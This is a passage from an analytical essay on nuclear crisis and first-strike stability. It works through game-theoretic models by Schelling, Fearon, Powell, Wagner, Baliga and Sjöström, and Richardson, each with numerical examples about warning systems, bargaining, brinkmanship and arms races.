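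Supporters of the programme worry more about other dangers. In *A New Strategic Review for a New Age*, Payne, Scheber and colleagues (2025) argue that the United States could face Russia, China and North Korea at the same time, perhaps acting together. They doubt that its roughly 1,660 deployed strategic weapons could cover all the Russian and Chinese targets that matter for deterrence, and they want strategic missile defence re-examined. Their argument involves more than two countries, so a two-sided index cannot be used to assess it.

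### Three or more sides

In his memoir, Kent credits Jerry Bracken (not Paul Bracken, the critic of alerts), among others, with extending the method to several countries in the early 1990s. In *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* (1995), Best and Bracken measured the incentives of all the major nuclear powers, in every possible coalition, to refrain from a pre-emptive attack. The number of ways one country or group can attack another grows quickly, from two with two countries to 180 with five.

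Best and Bracken found that small to medium defences in the United States and Russia usually lower stability when those two are the only nuclear powers, but raise it in a world with several. The defences make both countries more inclined to pre-empt and everyone else less inclined, and the second effect is larger when summed over all the coalitions. However, the total could improve while the most dangerous relationship gets worse. For example, a smaller incentive for France to join an attack on Russia does not make up for a larger American one. A 1998 follow-up, *Multipolar nuclear stability*, still described the effect of additional nuclear powers as not well understood.

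Canavan's paper treats each pair of countries separately. Two strong countries have about 5,000 weapons each, and a third starts with 300 and builds up. One of the strong countries has to divide its forces between the other two. This hardly affects its relationship with the other strong country, but its relationship with the weak one is far less stable. In the model, its cost of striking the weak country first is about 0.1, compared with 0.38 for inaction, because the weak country would retaliate with fewer than 100 warheads. The strong country also has a reason to strike soon, before the weak country's force grows.

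In the model, the weak country then has an incentive to pre-empt, although doing so costs it about 0.9. This result is less convincing, because the weak country's costs of striking first and second are both very high and close together, leaving it little to gain by going first. The strong country's temptation to strike is the more serious result. It again depends on the cost of inaction, and disappears if that cost is lowered below 0.1. Canavan notes that no such strikes have happened, and infers that real governments care less about damaging their rivals than the model assumed.

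The same paper finds that the arrangement looks stable at every force level if the weak country and the second strong one count as a single side. Merging them hides the dangerous pair. For most purposes, the least stable pair is probably a better guide than a total over coalitions, because a war between any two of the countries would be a catastrophe.

Coalitions still matter if two countries might actually attack together. The Wilson Center (2023) warned that rivalry among the United States, Russia and China threatens both crisis stability and arms-race stability. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, published by the Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) argues that any two of three nuclear peers could achieve first-strike superiority over the third. Peters concludes that the United States should abandon mutual vulnerability and develop more offensive options and missile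 defences.

As a rough check using the worked case, suppose two countries in posture B attack a third. They need only 200 warheads for its silos and have 2,800 left between them, while the victim still has 540. If the victim divides its retaliation equally, each attacker's C1 is about 0.25, half what it would be for a country attacking alone. If the victim aims everything at one attacker, that country's C1 is 0.44 and its partner's is close to zero. Neither attacker can know beforehand which of them the victim would target, and each has a reason to let the other appear to lead the attack. Peters is right that a partner makes a first strike more attractive, but the victim's 500 warheads at sea could still destroy about 40 percent of what either attacker values.

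## How fear of attack becomes a reason to attack

An ally, a missile defence or a weaker enemy submarine force can reduce a government's losses from striking first. But as long as it loses nothing by staying at peace, a government in posture B is worse off starting a war unless it thinks the other side is about to start one. The force calculation shows how much fear would justify a strike, but not how much fear there is or whether one government's fear increases the other's.

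### The strike threshold

Let q be the chance that the other side attacks. In posture B, each government does better by striking once q exceeds its strike threshold, C1/C2, which is about 55 percent. The Kent–Thaler index is the product of the two sides' thresholds, so a low index means that at least one side would prefer to strike even when q is low.

Ellsberg built the threshold from utilities, numbers that represent both which outcomes a government prefers and how it would choose between gambles. The Soviet utilities were meant to be American estimates of Soviet preferences, but Ellsberg left them as letters without assigning figures. He proposed a second measure, the gap between the value of waiting and the value of striking at the current level of fear. A large gap gives some protection if the estimates are wrong or circumstances change. Ellsberg thought it would also make a government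 take more care to prevent accidents and unauthorised attacks.

The two measures can rank countries differently. A country with a C1 of 0.20 and a C2 of 0.25 has a threshold of 80 percent, well above the 55 percent of posture B. But if this country and one in posture B both put the chance of attack at 10 percent, their gaps are about 0.18 and 0.41. If the cost of peace rose to 0.20, perhaps from losing a limited war, striking would become the better choice only for the first country.

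### Schelling's first model

Neither measure explains where q comes from. In his surprise-attack paper, reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked whether q could grow by itself as each side reacted to the other's fear.

Schelling first tried writing each side's fear of attack as a series. One side estimates the chance that the other really wants to attack, then the chance that the other thinks the first side wants to attack, and so on. He dropped this approach because each term is a separate guess, unconnected to the others. The series ends when the person guessing runs out of time or patience.

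He then turned to a game in which each side either holds back or attacks. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the same.

| | Other side holds back | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | −0.5 |
| Attack | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides, so Schelling assumed that two rational players would recognise this and choose it. He then gave each side a small chance of attacking anyway, because it is irrational, makes a mistake, or prefers war, contrary to the payoffs in the table. Both sides know these chances, so each can work out whether it does better by planning to hold back or by attacking deliberately.

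The first and last rows below are Schelling's, and the middle two apply his payoffs close to the point where the answer changes.

| Outside chance for each side | Value if both plan to hold back | Value of attacking a side that plans to hold back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.40 | Both hold back |
| 49% | 0.260 | 0.255 | Both hold back |
| 51% | 0.240 | 0.245 | Both attack |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.10 | Both attack |

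Fear does not compound in this game. At 49 percent, each side can see that the other's outside chance is not quite enough to justify an attack, and that the other has reached the same conclusion, so neither side's fear grows. At 51 percent both attack for certain, so the chance of a deliberate attack jumps from zero to one. Schelling got the same result when he let the players move in turn. Either the first player attacked at once or nobody chose to attack.

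If h is the value of a successful surprise attack and −h the value of suffering one, both sides hold back as long as each outside chance is below 1 − h. Here h is 0.5, so the limit is 50 percent. Ellsberg's formula gives 33 percent for the same payoffs. The limits differ because Ellsberg and Kent assume that a government that strikes always gets the benefit of going first, even when both sides attack. Schelling allows for the possibility that the enemy's attack is already on its way, which makes striking less attractive. If a simultaneous attack in posture B cost each side 0.70, halfway between C1 and C2, the threshold would be 71 percent instead of 55 percent.

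A footnote in the chapter gives an example in which one side has a 60 percent outside chance of attacking and the other has 20 percent. The calmer side attacks in self-defence, the erratic side expects this, and both end up with a payoff of zero. If the calmer side were visibly unable to launch a surprise attack, it would have no reason to attack, and both would get more than zero. Schelling compares this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

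### When fear does compound

Schelling thought that each side's fear could still feed the other's when people don't calculate. A frightened homeowner is more likely to shoot, which frightens the burglar and makes him more likely to shoot too. A committee could behave in a similar way even if every member were rational. Each member needs a different level of danger to vote for an attack, so the number of votes rises with the danger, and the result may depend on who is absent that day.

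Uncertainty about the other side's threshold has much the same effect. Let a be the chance that a government attacks without provocation. Otherwise it attacks only if its fear exceeds its threshold, and F(q) is the share of possible thresholds that lie below q. If both sides reason alike, the chance of attack has to satisfy

$$q = a + (1-a)\,F(q)$$

If thresholds are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 and a is 0.19, no government has a threshold low enough to attack out of fear, and q stays at 0.19. If a is 0.21, governments with thresholds just above 0.2 will attack out of fear. That raises q to about 0.22, which leads a few more to attack, and q keeps rising toward 1, the only value that satisfies the equation.

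It can take many rounds of adjustment for q to approach certainty. When a is 0.21, q passes 50 percent only after 37 rounds, compared with seven when a is 0.25. Governments have time to interrupt the process if each round is an alert or a troop movement, but they may not if each round is a step in somebody's reasoning or a machine's response.

When *a* is below 0.2, certainty of attack is also self-fulfilling, but it is fragile. If *a* is 0.1 and a government puts the chance of attack at 90 percent, that fear justifies an estimate of only 89 percent. Repeating the calculation eventually brings the estimate back to 10 percent.

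The jump depends on how the thresholds are spread. Thresholds can exceed 1, as they do in posture A, where a government loses more by going first than by going second. If they run evenly from 0.2 to 1.5, more than a third of possible governments would never strike out of fear. If a is 0.25, q then settles at about 0.32, so fear adds about seven percentage points, the kind of gradual multiplier that Schelling had been looking for.

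At the other extreme, if thresholds start at zero, any risk of an unprovoked attack, however small, makes attack certain. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) proved a result of this kind for two governments deciding whether to arm. A tiny share of governments would arm whatever the other did. Some others are so close to that type that this tiny risk makes them arm too, which gives still others a reason to arm. Under some conditions, both sides are then certain to arm, even though both almost certainly prefer that neither does.

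Talking can keep fear from causing an arms race. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each government can send a friendly or hostile non-binding message before it decides whether to arm. The most peaceful and the most aggressive governments both send friendly messages, because both mainly want the other side not to arm. Fairly tough governments send hostile ones, because they care most about finding out what the other side will do. If the most aggressive type is rare enough, talking reduces the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero. Baliga and Sjöström warn that talking would not help if the advantage of striking first were so large that a government preferred attack to peace. Nor would it fix problems caused by faulty warning equipment.

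Fear can also restrain a government. Baliga and Sjöström (2019) show in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* that a government in a territorial dispute may hold back to avoid a collision when it expects its rival to push forward, especially if a war would be very damaging. But in their model, a government can concede after the other side has moved. They note that surprise attacks, which lead straight to war, could have the opposite effect.

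### Private information

Schelling's rational players keep the peace partly because he assumed that they would choose the outcome that is best for both. His payoff table also allows a worse outcome, in which both attack. If each side is sure that the other will attack, it does better by attacking too, because it gets 0 instead of −0.5. Something other than the payoffs must therefore determine what each side expects.

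*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) adds a small amount of private information to a model in which two groups repeatedly choose between peace and attack until one attacks. Without the private information, both groups know exactly what peace is worth, and lasting peace is possible whenever it is worth more than a successful surprise attack. How much a victim would lose makes no difference in that case, because neither group expects to be attacked.

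In their second version, each group sees its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace. Each holds back if its estimate is above some cut-off and attacks if it is below. A group whose estimate falls exactly on the cut-off can't tell which side of it the other's estimate is on, and in the symmetric case it has to treat the other's choice as roughly a coin toss. This remains true however small the errors become. Peace therefore survives only if holding back is the better reply to a 50 percent chance of attack. In terms of payoffs, the condition is

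$$U_{\text{peace}} - U_{\text{first}} > U_{\text{both}} - U_{\text{second}}$$

The left side is what a group gives up by attacking a peaceful opponent, and the right side is what it saves by attacking an opponent that is also attacking.

In the worked case, the strike threshold therefore has to be above 50 percent. Posture B passes narrowly at 55 percent. With 200 warheads at sea instead of 500, the threshold drops to 37 percent and the posture fails. But if the cost of a simultaneous attack is halfway between C1 and C2, the threshold with 200 at sea is 54 percent and the posture passes. The Kent–Thaler method doesn't calculate the cost of a simultaneous attack, so it can't be used to determine which result is right. With Schelling's own payoffs, both sides of the condition equal 0.5, which is exactly on the boundary.

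The same condition explains why weapons that deter under certainty may not deter when information is private. Suppose each group gets 100 from peace, 60 from attacking first, 30 from a simultaneous attack and 0 from being attacked first. Attacking a peaceful opponent loses 40 and attacking an aggressive one saves 30, so peace holds. Deadlier weapons on both sides then lower the three war payoffs to 55, 20 and −30. War is now worse for everyone, and a surprise attack is less tempting. If both groups knew the payoffs exactly, peace would be easier to keep. But when information is private, peace fails, because attacking an aggressive opponent now saves 50 and attacking a peaceful one loses only 45.

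Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that weapons of intermediate power, such as automatic rifles in a civil war, may make peace harder to keep, while nuclear weapons should generally deter attacks. They also find that peace can be easier to keep between unequal groups than between equal ones, because the stronger group has little to fear from being attacked first and the weaker one gains little by attacking first. The weaker group still needs enough weapons to inflict serious losses on an unprovoked attacker.

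Their argument about nuclear weapons fits weapons that can survive an attack much better than nuclear weapons in general. It assumes that with very large stocks of weapons, the gap between going second and attacking at the same time shrinks to its minimum, as it would if everyone were destroyed either way. But their model represents a group's weapons by a single number and doesn't separately count how many could survive an attack. In posture B without the submarines, each country has 1,000 nuclear warheads, but an attacker can destroy nearly all of the other country's, and the strike threshold is only 21 percent.

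### Missed attacks and false alarms

So far the model has taken the unprovoked risk, a, as given. In the second half of the surprise-attack paper, Schelling made part of it a choice. By then American bombers were taking off on warning, and Wilson describes officials on both sides worrying about these flights in April 1958. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviet Union might mistake one for a real attack and launch its own. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, imagined two bomber fleets meeting over the Arctic, with each side's crews concluding that the other country had started a war.

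A warning system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, for example by mistaking seagulls for bombers. For a given budget, a government can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Schelling let R be the chance of detecting a real attack and B the chance of attacking because of a false alarm, with B rising as R rises. A government that becomes more afraid orders its officers to act on weaker evidence. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side a reason to act on weaker evidence too. Fear now compounds between rational players because each adjusts its probability of attacking instead of choosing between war and peace.

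The process settles down if the product of each side's response to a change in the other's risk is less than one. Schelling uses "stable" in this mathematical sense, so a stable point can still be dangerous. Wilson illustrates the model with invented numbers in which the chance of a mistaken attack is 40 percent with no detection and 70 percent with perfect detection. The stable point is then about 68 percent for each side. The value of the game there is 0.10, compared with 0.36 if both sides switched their warning systems off.

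Both sides would gain from switching off their warning systems, though neither wants to do so alone. In Schelling's payoffs, one side's loss from being surprised equals the other's gain, so when both improve their detection equally, those effects cancel and the added false alarms hurt both. The result also depends on surprise attack being worth less than peace. If it were worth more, some warning would be needed to deter deliberate attacks.

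An agreement to relax would be hard to check, since inspectors can see a radar but not the orders for interpreting its signals. Schelling therefore suggested improving the equipment, perhaps with the richer side paying for the other side's.

How likely an attack is after an alarm also depends on how likely it was beforehand. For example, a warning system might detect 95 percent of attacks and give a false alarm on one day in a hundred. If the chance of attack is one in 10,000, as on a quiet day, an alarm raises it to about 1 percent. If the chance is already 2 percent, as in a crisis, the same alarm raises it to 66 percent, which is above posture B's strike threshold. If a second, independent system of the same quality then detects nothing, the chance falls to 9 percent.

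*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) uses the same kind of updating in a model of the days before Pearl Harbor. An intelligence analyst revises the probabilities as reports arrive and must decide when to alert a superior. Waiting makes a false alert less likely but leaves less time to respond. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites arguments that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave even less time. It also recounts how Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983, judged a system's report of an American attack to be a computer error and did not pass the warning on.

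According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), American officials worry first about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about an attack their warning systems miss. The difference makes sense if China expects few of its weapons to survive a surprise attack.

### What launch on warning changes

Launch on warning can raise the strike threshold a great deal. If both countries in posture B could always fire their missiles before the attacking warheads landed, hitting silos would achieve nothing. Each side would lose 0.84 in a war, whoever started it, and both thresholds would rise from 55 percent to 100 percent. If only one country adopted the policy, its enemy's threshold would rise to about 94 percent but its own only to 59 percent, so the main benefit is that the enemy has less reason to strike.

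Carrying out the policy is harder to justify. Suppose an attack really is under way, with 200 warheads heading for the silos and the rest for cities and industry. Launching at once can't stop them, but it lets the victim retaliate with 1,500 warheads instead of 540, which lowers its cost from 0.90 to 0.79. If the alarm is false, launching starts a war with a cost of 0.84. A government should therefore launch only if it is at least 89 percent sure that the attack is real, well above the 66 percent in the example above.

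A government that calculated this way might therefore refuse to launch, and an enemy would be less deterred if it knew this. Making the launch more automatic would restore the threat but remove the person who might doubt the alarm.

If launch on warning gives each side a 1 percent chance of launching on a false alarm in any one crisis, the chance of accidental war over fifty independent crises is about 63 percent. The policy also removes the danger that one side's fear of attack will pass 55 percent. Unless crises often bring governments close to that level of fear, launch on warning seems to add more danger than it removes.

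In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960), Schelling favoured retaliatory forces less prone to accidents and "less in need of striking quickly" to avoid destruction. The worked case supports this, because if each country kept all 1,500 warheads on submarines at sea, both thresholds would be 100 percent, the same as with perfect launch on warning, but neither government would have to act on an alarm within minutes.

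## Bargaining in a crisis when striking first pays

In the models so far, a frightened government can only strike or wait, but real governments can also offer a deal, back down, or push a little harder to see whether the other side gives way. Even in posture B, war has a cost of 0.50 for the country that strikes first and 0.90 for the other, so a wide range of settlements would leave both countries better off than a war. An account of how fear leads to war also has to explain why the two countries wouldn't settle.

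### When a deal can hold

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives one explanation, using the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated meetings don't build trust, because whoever is cheated may be killed and so unable to retaliate.

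To turn this into a condition, suppose states A and B are arguing over something worth 1, and a deal would give A a share x and B the rest. A wins a war with probability $p_f$ if it attacks first and $p_s$ if B does. War costs them $c_A$ and $c_B$. A will keep the deal only if its share is worth at least as much as attacking:

$$x \ge p_f - c_A$$

B wins with probability $1 - p_s$ if it attacks first, so it will keep the deal only if $1 - x \ge 1 - p_s - c_B$, which is the same as

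$$x \le p_s + c_B$$

Some value of x satisfies both conditions only if

$$p_f - p_s \le c_A + c_B$$

The gain from moving first can therefore be no larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose each side has a 60 percent chance of winning if it moves first and a 40 percent chance if it moves second.

| Cost of war to each side | Least A will accept | Most B will leave for A | Deals that hold |
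|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 only |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |

In the last row, both states would still be better off with an even split than with a war. If each had an even chance of going first, war would be worth 0.45 to each. But either could get 0.55 by attacking while the other kept to the split, so neither can rely on the other to keep to it.

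Powell (2006) traces the difficulty of bargaining when striking first pays to large, rapid shifts in power, which also explain why states attack rivals that are growing stronger. A government that accepts a deal gives up the first move, so its chance of winning a war may fall at once from 60 percent to 40 percent.

Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often remove every possible deal. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, they did not reason that one side would attack whatever diplomacy achieved. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thought the advantage more often narrows the range of possible deals, which makes other obstacles harder to overcome. For instance, if the thing in dispute is hard to divide, a narrow range may not contain any practical division.

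A first-strike advantage can also give a government a reason to hide its strength. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan was willing to compromise, and might have got better terms by showing Russia how strong it was. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it merely claimed to be strong, and explaining how it planned to win could have ruined the plan.

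### Better odds or lower losses

Fearon separates three meanings of "offensive advantage". An attacker may be more likely to win, as in the example above. It may suffer lower losses, which narrows the range of deals but can't eliminate it as long as attacking still involves some loss. Or the technology may make total victory and total defeat both more likely, which can widen the range because states that care mostly about survival will fear war more.

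Kent and Thaler's index mainly measures lower losses. To apply Fearon's condition to posture B, let V be what the disputed thing is worth, on the scale where 1 is everything a country values. Each side compares a deal with striking first, so its relevant cost of war is C1, and a deal can hold if

$$V(p_f - p_s) \le C1_A + C1_B$$

C1 is 0.50 for each country, so the right side is 1.0. Even if whoever struck first always won the disputed thing, a deal could still hold unless that thing were worth more than everything the country values. Without submarines at sea, C1 drops to 0.17 and the limit drops to 0.34, or 34% of everything the country values. A government probably values a border province at less than that, but it may value its own survival at more.

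C2 doesn't appear in the condition because Fearon's governments know each other's payoffs, so once a deal is worth more to both than attacking, neither has a reason to expect an attack. The condition tests whether a government would be tempted to break a peace it trusted, whereas C1/C2 measures how much distrust would make it strike. Posture B has a low index of 0.31 but a very wide range of deals, so its danger comes almost entirely from fear of being attacked.

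In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, slight private doubts about the value of peace are enough to cause an attack, and talking helps only if each side believes what it hears. Fearon therefore seems too quick to conclude that fear alone is not much of a problem. He argued that if neither state wants to attack unless the other will, the two governments should be able to keep the peace by talking.

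### The option to submit

*Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) identifies four general conditions that together guarantee that nobody strikes first in a crisis, even when doing so brings a real advantage. Powell also argues that the usual analysis focuses too much on first-strike advantages, which are only one of several interacting factors.

In Powell's games, two nuclear powers know each other's preferences. Powell assumes that each would rather submit, giving the other side what it wants in the crisis, than fight a general nuclear war. Canavan disputed this assumption.

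An example much simpler than Powell's games, with different assumptions from his four, shows why this option matters. A government in posture B loses 0.50 if it strikes and 0.90 if the other side does. Suppose it loses 0.30 if it submits, which ends the crisis for certain. If it waits, it loses nothing unless the other side attacks.

| Chance that the other side attacks | Cost of waiting | Cost of submitting | Cost of striking |
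|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If the government could only strike or wait, it would strike once it put the chance of an attack above 55 percent. If it can also submit, it does so at 33 percent and never reaches the point of striking. The other government can work this out, so it has no reason to fear a deliberate attack. If both governments are in this position, neither has reason to fear one, and the chance of attack stays at zero even though C1 is well below C2.

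The result depends heavily on the cost of submitting. If that cost were 0.60, perhaps because the leaders expected to lose power or their lives, the government would lose less by striking than by submitting. It would then strike once its fear passed 55 percent, just as in the threshold model. An analyst therefore needs to compare C1 with the cost of submitting, which Kent and Thaler's method doesn't estimate.

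For submission to work, the other side must also receive the message and believe it in time to call off any attack it has already ordered. If the chance that it attacks anyway is r, the expected cost of submitting is 0.30 + 0.60r, which is more than the cost of striking when r is above one in three. A government could easily put r that high if it thought missiles might be minutes from launch, or if its rival had handed the decision to an automatic system. Submission is most reliable early in a crisis, when fear is low and the government has less need of it.

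A third nuclear power makes stability harder to guarantee. In *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell, 2009), a chapter of a book that first appeared in 1990, Powell shows that a crisis among M powers is completely stable if the threshold of inevitability, meaning how likely war must seem before a first strike is justified, is above

$$\frac{M-1}{M}$$

The condition requires two-thirds for three powers and 80 percent for five. If posture B's strike threshold of 55 percent is the right figure to use, it no longer meets the condition once a third power joins the crisis. War doesn't necessarily follow, because a crisis can be stable without meeting the condition. Part of the difficulty may be that submitting to one rival doesn't stop the others from fighting.

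Barry O'Neill's 1990 survey, *International Relations Applications of Game Theory*, points out that Powell's result also assumes complete information. This assumption is just as important, because a government that doesn't know how its rival feels about submission can't rule out that the rival would rather strike than submit. Even if the government would prefer to submit, it has a reason to fear attack that it wouldn't have under complete information.

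In *Crisis stability games* (1993), Jerome Bracken and the economist Martin Shubik tested how robust the result was by adding detail to a then-recent model of escalation, which O'Neill's survey identifies as Powell's. They found that whether the solution included a pre-emptive strike could depend on the structure of the game and the values of the outcomes. Powell's theorem therefore does not show that nuclear crises are safe in general, but it does show that C1 can be lower than C2 without giving anyone a reason to attack. A low index is thus not enough to establish that a crisis is unstable.

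### When events get out of control

Schelling argued that a government can use nuclear weapons to put pressure on another, even if neither would ever choose a nuclear war, by threatening to raise the risk that one starts anyway. During a crisis, alerts, naval encounters and local fighting all make it more likely that events will get out of control. In what strategists call brinkmanship, each side accepts a little more of this shared risk, hoping that the other will find it too much and back down.

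*Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it would accept in order to prevail. In the example above, the state's loss is 0.30 if it loses the dispute and 0.90 if it is struck, so its resolve is 0.30/0.90, or 33 percent. Resolve rises with how much a government would lose by giving in and falls with how bad the possible war would be.

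Suppose the other government's resolve is only 20 percent and both sides know it. The less resolute government can't win, because its rival will always accept more risk. It does better to give way at once than to run a risk and give way later, so there is no crisis. Powell concludes that brinkmanship crises happen only when the two sides are unsure which is more resolute. Each may then push on, believing the other will stop first.

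This account does not involve a deliberate first strike, but a first-strike advantage can still make the loss of control more dangerous. Once leaders suspect that an unauthorised launch or a false alarm has set off the other side's forces, they may doubt that submitting would stop the attack. If they do, the threshold model applies again.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gives some support to the idea of shared risk. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision by either side, were willing to accept some risk of it, and consciously used this risk to limit Soviet options. However, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *'We Haven’t Got But One More Day'*, argue that both sides lost control over the risk. If so, a government can't count on raising the danger to a chosen level and holding it there,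 as the simplest version of brinkmanship requires.

Powell also finds that a national missile defence is likely to raise the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States unless it is extremely effective. This can happen even if American leaders judge their defence accurately. If the defence reduced the expected loss in the example from 0.90 to 0.60, resolve would rise from 33 to 50 percent, and the protected government could rationally push a crisis further. The index can't measure this effect because it compares the consequences of attacks and leaves out how hard governments will press a dispute.

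### Counterforce as a last resort

Both superpowers spent heavily on counterforce weapons, which could destroy each other's missiles, although neither could expect to disarm the other. *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First* (Wagner, 1991) uses game theory to show that this spending, which some critics thought irrational, could be rational. In Wagner's models, a state uses counterforce weapons to persuade its adversary that there is some chance it will strike first as a last resort. The state doesn't have to be confident that such a strike would succeed.

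The worked case shows how this might happen. When each country in posture B has 500 warheads at sea, the cost of striking (C1) is 0.50 and the cost of submitting is 0.30, so a cornered government submits. If each has only 100 at sea, C1 falls to about 0.25 and a cornered government would rather strike. A country that got better at finding enemy submarines could lower its own C1 some way towards 0.25, and its rival might not know how far.

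Suppose the rival would gain 0.10 by forcing the government to submit, but would lose 0.90 if the government struck instead. If there is no chance of a strike, the rival risks nothing by pressing its demand. Once the chance passes 10 percent, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain, and the rival does better not to press the demand. An ability to strike first can therefore protect a country, or an ally it has promised to defend, from demands it would otherwise have to accept.

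The drawback is that each side now has a reason to fear the other. Wagner relaxes the assumption about information that makes Powell's crises safe, and studies cases in which information is incomplete and striking first brings an advantage. In the example, the 10 percent that discourages a demand in peacetime also adds to the fear of attack once a crisis has begun for some other reason. Wagner's argument therefore gives a government a reason to want a lower C1, even though a lower C1 is no less dangerous in a crisis.

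### When fear makes a rival yield

Baliga and Sjöström's 2019 model allows for both effects of fear. Two governments each hold part of a disputed territory, and either can challenge the other by sending forces to occupy more of it. Each knows how much it would lose by making a challenge, but not how much the other would lose by making one. If only one challenges, the other can concede or fight, and in a fight the challenger may have a better chance of winning because it moved first. If both challenge at once, neither can back down, so they go to war and neither has the advantage of moving first.

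Baliga and Sjöström use the Himalayan border dispute between China and India to illustrate the danger of a collision. Both countries began pushing forces into remote, mostly unoccupied areas in 1958 and 1959. Neither wanted a war, but neither could easily retreat, and they fought one in 1962.

Their model can be used to calculate when a government that expects a challenge has more reason to make its own. Suppose both sides are equally strong and each holds half the territory. Suppose also that the value of a share is its square root, so losing land hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. The table gives the gain from challenging instead of holding back, before subtracting the challenger's own cost of doing so.

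| Cost of conflict | First mover's chance of winning | Gain if rival holds back | Gain if rival also challenges | Fear of a challenge makes a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60% | 0.25 | 0.10 | More cautious |
| 0.10 | 85% | 0.29 | 0.35 | More aggressive |
| 0.30 | 60% | 0.29 | 0.10 | More cautious |
| 0.30 | 85% | 0.29 | 0.20 | More cautious |

In the first row, a government that fights back after a challenge can expect a value of 0.40 − 0.10, or 0.30. It would get the same value from keeping 9 percent of the territory, so the challenger can demand the other 91 percent and avoid a war. This makes a challenge attractive if the rival is passive, but much less so if the rival is about to challenge too.

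In the second row, being caught holding back is so damaging that expecting a challenge makes a government more eager to move. With a conflict cost of 0.10, this happens when the first mover's chance of winning is above about 79 percent. If the conflict cost is above about 0.21, expecting a challenge makes a government more cautious, however large the first-mover advantage is.

A larger first-mover advantage makes conflict more likely overall, even where it doesn't change the effect of fear. Making war more costly can also make conflict more likely, because the victim of a challenge will concede more to avoid fighting, which makes a challenge more attractive. If the first mover has a 60 percent chance of winning, raising the cost of war increases the risk of conflict until the cost reaches 0.40, and then reduces it.

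Khrushchev seems to have understood the attraction of making the other side choose whether to start a war. He told an American visitor that Berlin was not worth a war to the United States. When asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, he said no, but added that the Americans were "the ones that have to cross a frontier".

Reassurance can help both sides when fear makes governments aggressive, but when fear makes them cautious, a government that looks weak invites a challenge. Baliga and Sjöström warn that a powerful missile defence could move two countries from the cautious case to the aggressive one by greatly reducing the cost of conflict. In the table, this happens if the cost falls from 0.30 to 0.10 while the first mover's chance of winning stays at 85 percent.

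These results apply better to the moves that lead up to a nuclear war than to a nuclear first strike. A government can still concede after a blockade or the seizure of a border post, but not once its silos are under attack. The damage a nuclear war would do is therefore reassuring only while each side still has time to give way.

### Can a low index prevent smaller wars?

Governments may avoid starting a conventional war if it would be likely to lead to a nuclear one. In the model from *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024), an incentive for either side to strike first with nuclear weapons greatly reduces the probability of conventional war. This result supports an old worry that a stable nuclear balance makes smaller conflicts safer to start.

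This complicates the case for a high index, but fewer crises do not necessarily mean less danger of nuclear war. For example, with a stable posture, two countries might have ten serious crises, each with a 1 percent chance of nuclear war, for a total risk of about 10 percent. With an unstable posture, fear might limit them to two crises, but each might have a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, for a total risk of 19 percent. The unstable posture would lower the total risk only if it reduced the number of crises by a larger factor than it increased the risk in each one. C1 and C2 alone are not enough to determine whether it would.

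## Modelling the arms race over time

C1, C2 and the index describe forces as they stand on a single day. Countries keep building and retiring weapons, so a posture that is stable now may not be stable in ten years. Researchers use arms race models to estimate where force levels are heading, and use some of them to assess whether war would be more likely at those levels.

### Richardson's equations

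Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who worked on the mathematics of weather, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His arms race model became widely known only in 1960, seven years after his death. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives it in this form, where x and y are the arms of two countries:

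$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g$$

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

The terms ky and lx represent each country's reaction to the other's arms. The terms ax and by, which Richardson called fatigue, slow each country's arming because of the expense of its own arms. The constants g and h are grievances, which make a country arm even if its neighbour has no weapons.

Force levels settle down if fatigue outweighs reaction, which means

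$$ab > kl$$

Only the products matter, so a country that reacts strongly needn't cause a runaway race if its rival reacts weakly.

Suppose two identical countries start with 1,500 missiles each. Every year each retires a fifth of its missiles (a = 0.2), builds 200 out of grievance (g = 200), and builds one more for every ten the other has (k = 0.1). Both forces then level off at g/(a − k), or 2,000 missiles. If each country instead builds one for every four the other has (k = 0.25), both forces grow without limit, reaching about 5,100 missiles each after ten years and 11,000 after twenty.

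Grievances can also be negative, which represents goodwill. If g is −100 in the second case, two countries that start with 1,500 missiles each will disarm completely, but if they start with 2,500 each, they will race without limit.

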